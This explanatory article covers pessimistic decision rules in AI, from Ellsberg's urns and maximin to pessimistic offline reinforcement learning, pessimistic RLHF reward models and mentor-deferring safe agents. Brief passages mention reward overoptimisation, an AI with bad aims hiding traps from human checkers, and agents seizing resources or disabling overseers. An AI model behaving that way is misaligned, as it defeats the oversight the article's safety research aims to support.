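# Pessimism as a Safety Property and as a Barrier to Cooperation

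## What does it mean for an agent to be pessimistic?

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is pessimistic when it chooses as if the worst case within a stated set of possibilities were true, or when it gives that case extra weight. The term describes how the agent chooses, so a pessimistic agent may think a good outcome likely and still prepare for a bad one. Statisticians and economists have studied such rules since the middle of the twentieth century for decisions where the probabilities are unknown. AI safety researchers now build them into agents because preparing for the worst case limits how bad an agent's results can be.

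Suppose a software agent runs a water-treatment plant. On Monday it must clean the filters, using either the usual procedure or a new, untested one. The usual procedure is worth 4, in units of money saved. The new one is worth 10 if it works and 0 if it fails. On Tuesday the agent can treat all the water itself, which is again worth 4, or split the load with a neighbouring plant whose agent it has never dealt with. Splitting is worth 10 if the neighbour does its share and 0 if it doesn't.

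The numbers are the same on both days, so an agent that looks only at the worst result turns down both the new procedure and the neighbour. Refusing the procedure on Monday looks like sound engineering, but refusing the neighbour on Tuesday may have deprived both works of something they could easily have had.

### Games and guarantees

A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for an agent. A policy is a complete plan: it assigns an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, to every situation the agent might meet. When the payoffs of several agents depend on one another's policies, the agents are playing a game. A Nash equilibrium of a game is a combination of policies from which no player can gain by changing its own policy alone. (Two drivers who both keep left are in one.)

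In a zero-sum game, such as chess, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. In a general-sum game, the players can both gain or both lose, as the two water works can. "Partner" here means any other agent in a general-sum game, whether or not it is friendly.

The maximin rule is to pick the action whose worst possible payoff is highest. The payoff that an agent can guarantee itself in this way, whatever the others do, is its security level:

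security level = max over own policies of (min over the others' policies of own expected payoff)

On Tuesday the security level is 4, because the agent can always treat the water alone. Randomising sometimes raises the security level. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a player who always makes the same move guarantees only −1, while one who picks each move with equal probability guarantees an average of 0. The guarantee holds whatever the other players want and however well they reason.

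### The worst case over a set

Plain maximin ignores whatever the agent knows about likelihoods. If trials on similar filters suggest that the new procedure works at least three times in ten, its worst-case payoff of 0 is a poor summary of it. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) gave a more general rule, which became standard through the version the two economists published in 1989.

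They began with a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B holds 100 balls, each black or red, in an unknown mix. A bet pays $100 if the ball drawn has the colour you named. People tend not to care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on urn A. No single probability fits this pattern, because the chances of drawing black and red from urn B would both have to be below one half, yet add up to one.

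Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed that a person facing urn B has too little information to settle on one probability distribution, and so considers a set C of them. The person then values each bet by its lowest expected payoff over the set:

V(action) = min over P in C of (expected payoff of the action under P)

The set C is called the ambiguity set. If payoffs are measured in dollars, a bet on urn A is worth $50. If C contains every possible mix, either bet on urn B is worth $0. If the person knows that urn B holds at least 30 balls of each colour, either bet on it is worth $30.

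Their theorem ties this formula to conditions on preferences. Most of the conditions are routine, but two are distinctive. Certainty-independence means that blending two options with the same sure thing, in the same proportion, never reverses their ranking. Uncertainty aversion means that a random mixture of two equally good options is never worse than either. Urn B shows why someone would want such a mixture. A person who hedges by tossing a fair coin to choose the colour wins with probability one half whatever the urn's mix of colours, so the toss is worth $50 even to someone who values each separate bet at $30.

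Suppose that on Monday the evidence puts the new procedure's chance of success between 0.3 and 0.8, with 0.6 as the best single estimate. An agent that relies on the best estimate values the procedure at 6 and runs it. A pessimistic agent values it at 3, the lowest expected payoff in the set, and keeps to the usual procedure. If further trials raise the lower end to 0.5, the pessimistic agent values the new procedure at 5 and runs it too. The decision therefore depends on the set of probabilities as well as the rule. The lowest value in the set is a guaranteed minimum for the expected payoff only if the set contains the true chance of success. If the true chance is 0.1, the expected payoff is 1, not the 3 or more that the original set implied.

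### The weighted form

A simpler version has a single dial. Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper (2007), in *Ambiguity and Social Interaction*, model a player who has an estimate of what the opponent will do but lacks confidence in it. Their general formula puts some weight on the best payoff, some on the worst and the rest on the expected payoff. With no weight on the best, it becomes

V = γ × worst payoff + (1 − γ) × expected payoff

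where γ, the degree of pessimism, runs from 0 to 1. At γ = 0 the agent simply maximises its expected payoff, and at γ = 1 it follows the maximin rule.

Suppose that on Tuesday the agent thinks the neighbour will do its share with probability 0.6. Splitting the load then has a worst payoff of 0 and an expected payoff of 6, so its value is V = 6 × (1 − γ). Working alone is worth 4 at any γ, so the agent relies on the neighbour when γ is below one third. For example, splitting is worth 4.8 at γ = 0.2 and 3 at γ = 0.5.

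That 3 matches Monday's figure for a reason. Giving half the weight to the worst payoff is the same as taking the worst case over every probability that blends the estimate, half and half, with any other probability at all. Blending 0.6 in that way gives the range from 0.3 to 0.8, which was Monday's ambiguity set. As Eichberger and colleagues point out, the formula without optimism always amounts to a worst case over some set of probabilities, so γ can be read as a measure of how wide that set is. (Notation varies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses a weight α that falls on the best case, so a high α there means optimism.)

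### Three things that look like pessimism

Risk aversion is the attitude closest to pessimism. Someone who prefers one cup of coffee to a coin toss between none and two is risk-averse about coffee, even though the odds are known. Ellsberg's urns show the difference between the two attitudes. Both urns offer the same prize, so a person who merely dislikes risk, and who thinks the chance of drawing black is one half in each, has no reason to prefer urn A. Eichberger and colleagues cite experimental evidence that the two attitudes are distinct, and that the same person can dislike risk but welcome ambiguity.

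Caution about ambiguity is not always easy to distinguish from a dislike of risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes theories on which a rational person may give worse outcomes extra weight even when every probability is known, and γ in the weighted formula can represent that extra weight too. A workable test is to tell the agent the true odds, which should remove caution that came from ambiguity but not caution that came from a dislike of risk.

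A low estimate of success can produce the same refusal as pessimism. An agent that has no pessimism but estimates the neighbour's reliability at 0.3 values splitting the load at 3, as does a pessimist with an estimate of 0.6 and γ = 0.5. A bet that pays 10 if the neighbour fails and 0 otherwise would distinguish them. The agent with the low estimate values the bet at 7, while the pessimist values it at 2, half its expected payoff of 4. No single probability would justify the pessimist's low values for both splitting the load and betting against the neighbour. Eichberger and colleagues therefore call the weights in such formulas decision weights and reserve "probability" for the estimate.

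The same bet also reveals whether an agent believes that others are hostile. An agent convinced that the neighbour will sabotage it would value the bet at the full 10, while an agent following the maximin rule values it at 0, because the neighbour might do its share. Maximin leads to the policy that would be right against a malicious partner, without the agent having any opinion about whether the partner is malicious.

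### The world, the partner's behaviour and the partner's aims

On Monday the agent is unsure how the world works. Its ambiguity set contains world-models, which are hypotheses that predict observations and rewards from the agent's actions, and some of them predict that the new procedure wrecks the filters. On Tuesday the agent is unsure what its neighbour will do, so the set contains policies the neighbour might follow. Those policies depend on what the neighbour wants, and if the agent were unsure about that, the set would contain payoffs the neighbour might have.

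Assumptions about agents' aims narrow the range of their possible behaviour. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (2026) makes this exact by first working out which policies are optimal for each agent's own task, taken by itself. It then restricts each agent to those policies and searches for the combination that leaves one chosen agent worst off, as if a central controller were directing the rest.

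Suppose the neighbour earns 8 by doing its share and 2 by defaulting. An agent that knows this, and trusts the neighbour to choose the higher payoff, can rule out default, which raises its worst payoff from splitting the load from 0 to 10. It can't rule out default if the neighbour earns the same either way, since both choices are then optimal for the neighbour, or if it is unsure what the neighbour earns. Pessimism about the neighbour's aims therefore affects the agent's choice by changing which behaviours the agent considers possible.

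The world is harder to separate from the partner's behaviour, because a world-model can contain other agents. Suppose Tuesday's plan succeeds only if the neighbour opens a valve, with probability 0.75, and the connecting pipe holds, with probability 0.8. The world-model multiplies the two and predicts success with probability 0.6. Halving either probability lowers the prediction to 0.3, so an agent that sees only whether the water arrives can't tell the two resulting models apart. If the agent takes the worst case over world-models, it also takes the worst case over the neighbour's behaviour, whether or not its designers intended that.

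In learning theory, the standard Bayesian agent holds beliefs about environments that may contain other agents, as Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) describe in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. They also put the agent itself inside the model, so that it can treat its own choice as evidence about a partner that runs a similar program. For two identical copies, this rules out the case a pessimist would otherwise fear most, where one cooperates and the other doesn't.

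Some agents are designed to be pessimistic about their partners. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small maximin agent for one-step problems. It can average over hypotheses that have sensible probabilities, and it takes the worst case over those that don't. They present the resulting lower bound as useful for safety and motivate the work with environments that contain people, institutions and other AI agents. Such environments can respond to the agent's policy as well as to its individual actions. For example, a neighbour that expects the agent never to rely on it may stop keeping spare capacity, whereas a filter is equally reliable whether or not the agent trusts it.

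The mathematics makes it easy to overlook that difference. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) includes a theorem about an agent that can't see the full state of its environment and plans for the worst starting belief in a set. When the set contains every distribution over some group of states, this planning is equivalent to playing a zero-sum game against an opponent called "nature", which sees everything and picks the starting state. Treating nature as an enemy is harmless because it has no interests, but a partner has interests that may overlap with the agent's own.

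### Reasons for assuming the worst

People justify worst-case assumptions for different reasons, and some of these reasons carry over to new situations better than others. Buck Shlegeris's essay *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* distinguishes several that safety researchers tend to conflate. The essay is about how researchers should choose their assumptions, but most of its distinctions also apply to an agent's choices.

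One ground for pessimism is that something is optimising against you. If a capable AI with bad aims proposes actions and ten people check them for traps, the AI will probably find a trap that all ten miss, even if traps are rare among possible actions. A different ground is that most of the possibilities happen to be bad, in which case the risk depends on how common the bad ones are. Shlegeris gives the example of the training process that produces an AI. It may produce a dangerous system, but it isn't optimising for danger, so if half the systems it could produce were safe, there would be an even chance of getting a safe one. He admits that he confused these two arguments until the day before he wrote the essay.

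Cryptographers assume the worst for another reason. They design as if an eavesdropper reads every message, though they don't believe this, because a method that is secure under that assumption also works in easier conditions. Someone who thinks disaster unlikely may also concentrate on the worse scenarios because extra effort makes the most difference there. This reason is about dividing up effort, and it has no obvious counterpart for an agent choosing how to clean a filter. Another reason is that a plan can fail in many ways that are each improbable but worth preventing. The last reason, which Shlegeris credits to Ryan Greenblatt, is that people are generally too optimistic when they plan, but that looks more like a case for lowering the estimate than for raising γ.

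According to Shlegeris, Mary Phuong suggested sorting all this by asking when you should believe that things will go badly, and when you should concentrate on the cases where they do. On Monday nothing is searching for the agent's weak points, so the argument from an adversary doesn't apply. The cryptographer's reason still supports caution, because it gives the agent a guaranteed minimum wherever in the set the truth lies. On Tuesday the argument from an adversary applies if the neighbour profits from the agent's losses, which in a general-sum game depends on what the neighbour wants.

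Safety researchers have good reasons to want Monday's caution, for instance in an agent that defers to a human mentor when it is unsure. But an agent often uses one set of world-models for both the filters and the neighbour. Can a designer keep an agent pessimistic about untested procedures while still letting it rely on a partner when both would gain?

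## Why does pessimism help an agent that learns from fixed data?

Suppose the water plant's operators won't let the agent experiment. They give it the plant's old logs, which list what earlier operators did and how well it worked, and ask it for a cleaning policy. Learning how to act from a fixed record of past behaviour, with no new trials, is called offline reinforcement learning. The same problem arises with medical records and logs of human driving, since experiments on patients or in traffic are expensive and dangerous. Monday's caution has its clearest mathematical justification in this setting.

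### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

An agent that averages the logged rewards for each action and picks the action with the highest average tends to overestimate the value of its choice. Each average equals the action's true value plus some error. Even if the errors are positive as often as negative, an action is more likely to have the highest average if its error is positive. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0 and the logs contain one trial of each, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten results will be about 1.5 on average, so the agent will overestimate its chosen action by about that much.

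The same data determine both which action the agent picks and how wrong its estimate of that action is. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) call this a spurious correlation in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* Actions with few trials contribute most to the problem, because their averages vary most.

An agent that can keep experimenting soon corrects the mistake, because it tries the overrated action, gets less reward than it expected and lowers its estimate. Designers of such agents often add a bonus to the value of little-known actions so that the agent tries them and collects data, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. An offline learner can't test its estimates this way until it is already running the plant.

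Longer tasks make this worse. Many learners value an action by adding its immediate reward to the estimated value of the best action available afterwards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this later action may not appear in the data. Its estimate may be left over from the learner's random starting values, and nothing in the data would lower it. The error then spreads back to the estimates for every action that leads to that later one.

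### Subtracting a margin for error

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the logs contain 1,000 trials of action A, with an average reward of 0.6, and one trial of action B, with a reward of 1. An agent that chooses the action with the highest average reward picks B.

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, analyse a rule that first subtracts a penalty from each average:

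lower confidence bound = average reward − √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

Here n is the number of times the action was tried, k is the number of actions, and δ is the chance of error that the designer accepts. With two actions and δ = 0.2, the logarithm is ln 20, or about 3.

| Action | Trials | Average reward | Penalty | Lower confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| B | 1 | 1.00 | 1.22 | −0.22 |

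The agent now picks A. No reward can be as low as −0.22, so the figure means only that one trial guarantees nothing about B. If every trial of B gave a reward of 1, B would overtake A on the eighth.

The penalty comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to be from the true mean. With probability at least 1 − δ, here 80%, both true values lie within one penalty of their averages. The rule is therefore an example of Gilboa and Schmeidler's worst-case choice, with an ambiguity set built from the data. In that set, A's true value lies between 0.56 and 0.64, and B's can be anything from 0 to 1. Both ranges narrow with more trials.

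A longer record doesn't reliably help an agent that goes by the averages. For any record of 500 trials or more, Rashidinejad and colleagues can construct a problem in which the best action makes up over nine-tenths of the data and the agent still has an expected loss of nearly 0.3, because some rarely tried action nearly always has a high average by luck. With the penalty, the expected loss falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of trials.

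### Decisions in sequence

Cleaning a filter takes several steps, and each step affects what the agent can do next. Jin and colleagues extend the penalty to such tasks with an algorithm called pessimistic value iteration. It starts at the last step and works backwards, doing the following at each one:

1. For every state (the situation the agent is in) and every action, estimate the immediate reward plus the value of the state that follows. After the last step that value is 0.
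2. Compute a penalty, Γ, large enough that with high probability every estimate is within Γ of the figure that perfect knowledge of the environment would give.
3. Subtract the penalty from the estimate.
4. Cut the result off at 0 from below and at the highest reward still obtainable from above.
5. In each state, choose the action with the highest remaining value, and carry that value back to the step before.

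Suppose cleaning begins with either flushing or draining the filters and ends with a scrub. The logs contain many scrubs of flushed filters, with an average reward of 0.7 and a penalty of 0.1. They contain very few scrubs of drained filters, with an average reward of 0.9 and a penalty of 0.8. Subtracting the penalties makes the scrub worth 0.6 after flushing and 0.1 after draining. If the first step has a reward of 0.5 either way, with a penalty of 0.05, the total is 1.05 for flushing and 0.55 for draining. The agent therefore flushes, though without the penalties draining would score higher, at 1.4 to 1.2. The logs document draining itself well, but the agent avoids it because they contain so few examples of the scrub that follows.

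Jin and colleagues proved that, as long as the penalties are large enough in the sense of step 2,

loss compared with the best policy ≤ 2 × (total penalty expected along the best policy's path)

A pessimistic agent picks the action with the highest lower bound, and that action is worth at least its lower bound. The best action's estimate may be too low by as much as its penalty, and the agent then subtracts the penalty, so the best action's lower bound is at most two penalties below its true value. The agent's loss is therefore at most twice the best action's penalty. If A is the best action, this limit is about 0.08, whatever reward B's single trial gave. If B is the best, the limit is 2.4, which is too high to be useful, and the agent may lose up to about 0.4 by staying with A.

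The limit on the loss doesn't include the penalties of bad actions, so a lucky trial of a bad action can no longer do much harm. Some loss remains because the data may contain little information about the best policy, and Jin and colleagues showed that this loss is unavoidable. When rewards and transitions are linear in known features, no other method can do much better from the same data in the worst case.

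The algorithm also provides the guaranteed minimum that a safety engineer wants. With the same high probability, the policy's true value is at least the value the algorithm computed for it.

### Which data are enough

Earlier theory generally required the record to cover everything any policy might do. At the water plant, someone would have had to try every way of ruining the filters. The limit above involves only the best policy's path, so the record only needs to cover that path.

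Rashidinejad and colleagues measure coverage with a number called single-policy concentrability. For a given policy, it is the smallest C such that, for every state and action,

(how often the policy visits the state and takes the action) ≤ C × (how often the record does)

If the policy produced the data, C is 1. In a problem with a single decision, a policy that always takes A has C = 2 if A makes up half the data, and C = 100 if A makes up 1%. If A never appears, C is infinite and there is no guarantee. The loss grows roughly with √(C/N), where N is the total number of trials, so the agent needs about 50 times as much data for the same loss when A's share is 1% rather than 50%.

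Shi, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a pessimistic learner that never builds a world-model also needs data in proportion to C, even if the record omits most states and actions. The rule does nearly as well as any policy that the record covers well, whether or not that policy is the best one.

If the operators were experts, though, plain imitation can beat pessimism. In a single-choice problem where the best action makes up more than half the record, the expected loss of an agent that copies the most common action shrinks exponentially with the number of trials. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that no setting of δ lets the penalty rule match that rate while staying near-optimal on more mixed data.

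### The worst case over whole value functions

A penalty at every state can add up to more caution than the evidence warrants. Suppose a delivery of filters is equally likely to be type X or type Y. A chemical is worth 0.8 on one type and 0.2 on the other, but the engineers don't know which type it suits. An agent that takes the worst case separately for each type assigns 0.2 to both, so it values the chemical at 0.2. That is too low, because the chemical must suit one of the types, and its expected value before the delivery arrives is 0.5 whichever one that is.

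Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by taking the worst case over whole value functions. A value function assigns a value to every state and action at once. It fits the data if each value roughly equals the recorded reward plus the function's own value for what came next. For each policy, the method gathers all the functions that fit, finds the lowest value any of them gives to the starting state, and then picks the policy for which this minimum is highest:

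chosen policy = the π that maximises (min over functions f that fit the data under π of f(start, π))

In the filter example, two functions fit the data, one for each possibility, and both give 0.5 at the start. The coin toss in Ellsberg's problem works the same way, because the two colours can't both be unlucky. The guarantee requires the set of candidate functions to contain a close approximation to the truth, just as an ambiguity set must contain the true probability. The exact method is computationally impractical, and Xie and colleagues' workable version has a somewhat weaker guarantee.

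*Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (Yin and Wang, 2021) keeps a separate penalty for each state and action but bases it on both the number of trials and how much the outcomes vary. The agent then needs far fewer trials before it will rely on an action that always has the same result.

### When caution costs too much

Even a well-designed penalty can keep an agent from ever discovering that it was wrong. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) shows this with two slot-machine arms. The agent's data covers only the first arm, which pays out half the time, and the agent then gets 100 pulls of its own. With a heavy enough penalty, it pulls the first arm every time, even if the second always pays. An agent that averages over its uncertainty tries the second arm briefly, then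 keeps pulling whichever is better. It loses a little if the second arm is worse and gains a lot if it is better.

They then tested the idea on simulated robots. Their agent learned 100 world-models from the record and planned by simulating outcomes in them. In some runs they also subtracted a penalty wherever the world-models disagreed. Most of the tasks come from D4RL, which *Minari* (2026) describes as still the default benchmark for offline learning. D4RL scores a random policy at 0 and an expert at 100.

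| Average score by penalty weight | 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL walking and running (9 datasets) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| D4RL maze navigation (4 datasets) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

In the first row, a light penalty changes almost nothing and the heaviest one lowers the score by more than a quarter. These scores are averages, and the effect varies widely between datasets. On one dataset, collected from a moderately skilled one-legged hopping robot, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8.

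These results don't show that an offline learner can do without protection, because even the unpenalised agent stops imagining when its world-models disagree more than they do anywhere in the record. When Ni and colleagues made it stop much sooner, so that it relied less on imagined rewards and more on its own estimates of what would follow, those estimates soared and the D4RL walking and running average fell to 22.5. The comparison also favours the unpenalised agent, because they tuned it in the real simulator and reused its settings for the penalised runs. Such tuning is common, but a truly offline learner couldn't do it. The best rival on the first row, a method with built-in pessimism, scored 83.6.

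Which approach works better depends on the data, roughly as the theory predicts. The unpenalised agent was among the best methods on five of the seven datasets with middling quality and moderate coverage, but on only three of the fifteen with middling quality and narrow coverage. The narrow datasets leave many actions untested but still contain a decent policy to fall back on.

A large penalty does no harm if it is the same for every action. An agent that subtracts 10 from the value of every action makes the same choices as before. In *Generalization in offline RL*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) develop this point for agents that must cope with situations they weren't trained on. In their example, a robot arm learns to reach a target from four positions around a circle and must then reach it from any angle. They proved that the arm still succeeds with arbitrarily pessimistic values,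 provided the pessimism is the same at every training position and the best action stays clearly ahead. Milder pessimism can fail completely if it varies between positions, as it often does in offline learning because the data cover some positions better than others. A penalty has to be uneven to protect the agent from action B, but it should follow real differences in what the agent knows, and a rotated copy of a familiar position is largely familiar too.

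### Pessimistic reward models

Developers of language models face the overestimation problem in another form. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. The developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The reward model corresponds to the averages in the plant's logs. It overrates some responses, and training makes the language model more likely to produce them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who found that further training against an imperfect reward model eventually makes responses worse by a more reliable standard, even though the predicted reward may keep rising.

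The usual defence is a penalty for straying from a reference model, whose responses resemble the data. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) instead makes the reward model itself pessimistic. In each round, a language model writes 64 responses to a prompt, and the current reward model is used to select the highest-scoring one. Further training then lowers that response's score relative to an ordinary response, while requiring the reward model to keep predicting people's recorded choices, so a response keeps a high score only if the human comparisons support it.

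They tested this on a small language model that summarises texts, with a larger model judging its summaries against human ones. Without a penalty for straying from the reference model, the model trained on the ordinary reward model won 7.2% of comparisons, and the one trained on the pessimistic reward model won 40.8%. With the penalty, they won 40.2% and 36.0%. Pessimism alone therefore did only slightly better than the penalty alone, and combining the two did worse than either. The best model had also moved much further from the reference model than the usual penalty would allow, so that penalty rules out some good policies as well as bad ones.

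Caution at one stage of training might even worsen results at the next. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on fixed preference data at three levels of conservatism, then trained it further against a learned reward. Their measure of how far predicted reward exceeded true performance rose from 31 to 43 to 146 as conservatism increased. The evidence is weak, because three results would fall in this order by chance one time in six. The second stage's penalty also rose along with the first's, so the early caution may not be responsible. The measured range of the model's responses after the first stage was almost the same at all three levels, which counts against their suggestion that conservative training narrows it.

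### An environment that doesn't react

The guarantee for pessimistic value iteration depends on an assumption that Jin and colleagues call compliance. Every recorded reward and next state must come from the environment in which they evaluate the policy, and must depend only on the current state and action. The earlier operators could have chosen their actions in almost any way, even maliciously. But the environment must respond to each action in each state as it did when the operators recorded the data, whatever policy the agent now follows.

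Filters meet this condition well enough, but the neighbouring plant may not. If the logs contain too few cases of splitting the load for the agent to be confident in doing so, the agent may treat all the water itself, and the neighbouring plant may then give up its spare capacity.

The limit on the agent's loss still compares the agent with the best policy in the old environment, where the neighbour was ready to help. It doesn't count the loss of that readiness, which the agent's own caution caused. If the agent later tries to split the load and the neighbour can't do its share, the new log entry will make the original refusal look correct. The assumption that the environment still matches the data is even harder to satisfy in offline learning with several agents, because every partner may have changed its policy since the data was recorded.

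## What does a pessimistic agent with a mentor guarantee?

Unlike an offline learner, an agent that keeps learning while it runs the plant can test an action it is unsure about by trying it, but one bad trial might poison the water supply. The agent can avoid running such trials itself by deferring to a mentor, a human or trusted policy that chooses the action whenever the agent defers. This lets the agent see the results of new actions without choosing them.

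Cohen and Hutter designed an agent of this kind in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Nobody can list every outcome an agent should avoid, so they wanted theirs to also avoid disasters its designers hadn't thought of. The agent gets a single run with no restarts, and its environment may depend on everything that has happened so far.

### How the agent chooses

The agent starts with a list of world-models, possibly an infinite one, and gives each a weight, which is the probability that the model is true. After each observation it updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so models that predicted the observation well gain weight at the expense of the others. At every step it then does the following:

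1. Rank the world-models by weight.
2. Take models from the top of the ranking until their combined weight exceeds β, a fraction between 0 and 1 that the designer sets.
3. For each policy, find the lowest value that any model in this top set gives it. (The value is the expected future reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with later rewards counting for less.)
4. Choose the policy whose lowest value is highest.

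The top set is an ambiguity set, and a higher β makes it larger. Suppose the agent has four world-models for the new cleaning procedure:

| What the new procedure does in the model | Weight | Value of usual procedure | Value of new procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works well | 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Works slightly better than the usual one | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Cracks the filters | 0.12 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
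| Poisons the supply | 0.03 | 0.4 | 0 |

With β = 0.8, the top set contains the first two models. The new procedure is worth at least 0.5 in both, so the agent prefers it. With β = 0.95, the top set also contains the model in which the filters crack, and the agent stays with the usual procedure.

The more cautious agent would never learn that the new procedure works unless somebody else tried it, so it needs a rule for deferring. It doesn't know the mentor's policy, so it keeps a second set of weights over possible mentor policies and updates them whenever the mentor acts. At each step it draws one mentor policy and one world-model at random, according to their weights, and compares three numbers:

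- X is the value of following that mentor policy in that world-model.
- Y is the agent's pessimistic value, meaning the highest lowest value from step 4.
- Z is a random positive number, for example one drawn evenly from between 0 and 2.

The agent defers if X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0. Suppose β is 0.95, so Y is 0.4, and the agent thinks the mentor is as likely to use the new procedure as the usual one. If the agent draws the new procedure and the model in which that procedure works well, X is 0.9, so the agent defers if Z is below 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time. Over all possible draws, it defers about 8% of the time. The more the mentor might gain over the agent's own cautious plan, the more often the agent defers.

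The condition Y = 0 covers the case where every policy has value 0 in some model in the top set. Cohen and Hutter assume that real rewards never fall below a small positive number, so a value of 0 can only come from a model that wrongly predicts a disaster.

### What Cohen and Hutter proved

In the long run, the agent does at least as well as its mentor. With probability 1, any amount by which its policy's value falls short of the mentor's goes to zero. The probability that the agent defers to the mentor also goes to zero. Both results hold for any β below 1.

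The safety result concerns an event E that has never happened, such as an action that lets untreated water into the mains:

probability that the agent never causes E for the first time ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c_E × w(μ))

Here μ is the true world-model and w(μ) is its starting weight. A rival model, μ_E, is identical to μ until E happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. The number c_E is the starting weight of μ_E divided by w(μ), so c_E × w(μ) is the starting weight of μ_E.

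Suppose w(μ) is 0.01 and c_E is 0.1, so the rival starts with a weight of 0.001. With β = 0.9999, the agent avoids being the first to cause E with a probability of at least 90%, and with β = 0.99999 that rises to at least 99%. With β = 0.95, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. A period of mentor-led operation helps because the agent can gather evidence for the true model before it acts alone. If that raises the true model's weight to 0.5, β = 0.999 is enough to guarantee a probability of at least 98%.

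The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it. The theorem covers any event that a program could detect quickly enough, given the computing limits on the agent's world-models. But an event with a longer description will usually have a rival with less weight, which requires a higher β. The designers can't calculate the β they need because they don't know the true model's weight.

### Why the agent respects precedent

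The proof follows the rival model through the agent's life:

1. As long as E hasn't happened, μ and μ_E make identical predictions. No observation can favour one over the other, so the rival's weight stays at c_E times the truth's.
2. The truth rarely loses much weight. The chance that its weight ever falls to a tenth of its starting value is at most one in ten, the chance that it falls to a hundredth is at most one in a hundred, and so on.
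3. The rival's weight therefore probably stays above 1 − β. All the other models together then weigh less than β, so the top set has to include the rival.
4. In the rival model, any policy whose next action causes E is worth 0, so its lowest value is 0. If some other policy has a positive lowest value, the agent prefers it. If none does, then Y = 0 and the agent defers.

In the example with a 90% guarantee, 1 − β is a tenth of the rival's starting weight. The rival can drop out of the top set only if the truth's weight falls to a tenth of its starting value, and the chance of that is at most 10%.

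It follows that an unprecedented event is probably useless to the agent as a means to reward, because the agent's pessimistic value for any plan is zero once the plan reaches the event. Some researchers worry that a capable agent might seize resources or disable its overseers to collect more reward. The same reasoning applies to such actions if the agent has never taken them.

### A mentor who flips coins

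An agent with β very close to 1 does not necessarily become a copy of its mentor. Cohen and Hutter found a counterexample with two actions: heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 1/2. The mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin, so its average reward is 3/4. The agent's long-run share of heads stays above one half, whatever β is.

That is good for reward, but it shows a gap in the protection. Take an observer who is trying to tell whether a coin is fair or slightly biased towards heads, and let E be the event that the observer becomes 99% sure of the bias. E would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice, but it happens with probability 1 when the agent is in charge.

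This doesn't contradict the safety theorem, which only limits who takes the last step. When β is close enough to 1, the flip that pushes the observer over 99% must usually be the mentor's. The agent brings the observer close to 99%, and the mentor then completes the event by behaving as it always has. A gradual disaster could happen in the same way, so a mentor that is safe when it works alone may not be safe when it takes over from the agent.

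### What the guarantees leave out

All three results assume that one of the agent's world-models is true. This assumption is mild if the agent considers every computable world-model, but then nobody can run the agent. If the agent considers few enough models to be practical, the true one may well be missing. Aryal and colleagues give misspecified models as a reason for using maximin, and their framework allows hypotheses that describe only part of the world. Cohen and Hutter's proof, however, requires the agent to give the true model some weight.

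The results about reward and deferral also hold only eventually, with no bound on how long that takes. They compare the agent with a mentor who takes over from the agent's current state. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) object that this standard doesn't penalize permanent mistakes. An agent that wrecked the plant in its first week would meet the standard, because a mentor who inherited the wreck could do no better.

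The agent avoids good novelty as well as bad. The proof doesn't require E to be harmful, so a rival model exists for a cure or a first deal with a neighbouring plant, just as it does for a poison. Cohen and Hutter still expect a very cautious agent to outperform people, because people often miss patterns that are 99% likely to be real given their own observations. Their argument for this is informal, and they prove that an agent does better only in the case of the coin-flipping mentor.

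### Golden handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) improves on several of these points with a simpler design. Its agent maximises ordinary expected reward rather than a minimum over world-models, but some of its world-models include a very large loss, −L, even though real rewards always lie between 0 and 1. In familiar situations, long experience of good rewards makes the loss seem unlikely, but in a new situation the agent can't rule it out and has little to gain by risking it.

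The agent defers to its mentor whenever its best expected value is −1 or below. If it assigns probability p to losing L from now on, and can otherwise get at most 1, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. With L = 999, a 0.2% chance of the loss makes it defer. It also hands control to the mentor at random, for stretches that become rarer and longer, to see whether the mentor knows something better.

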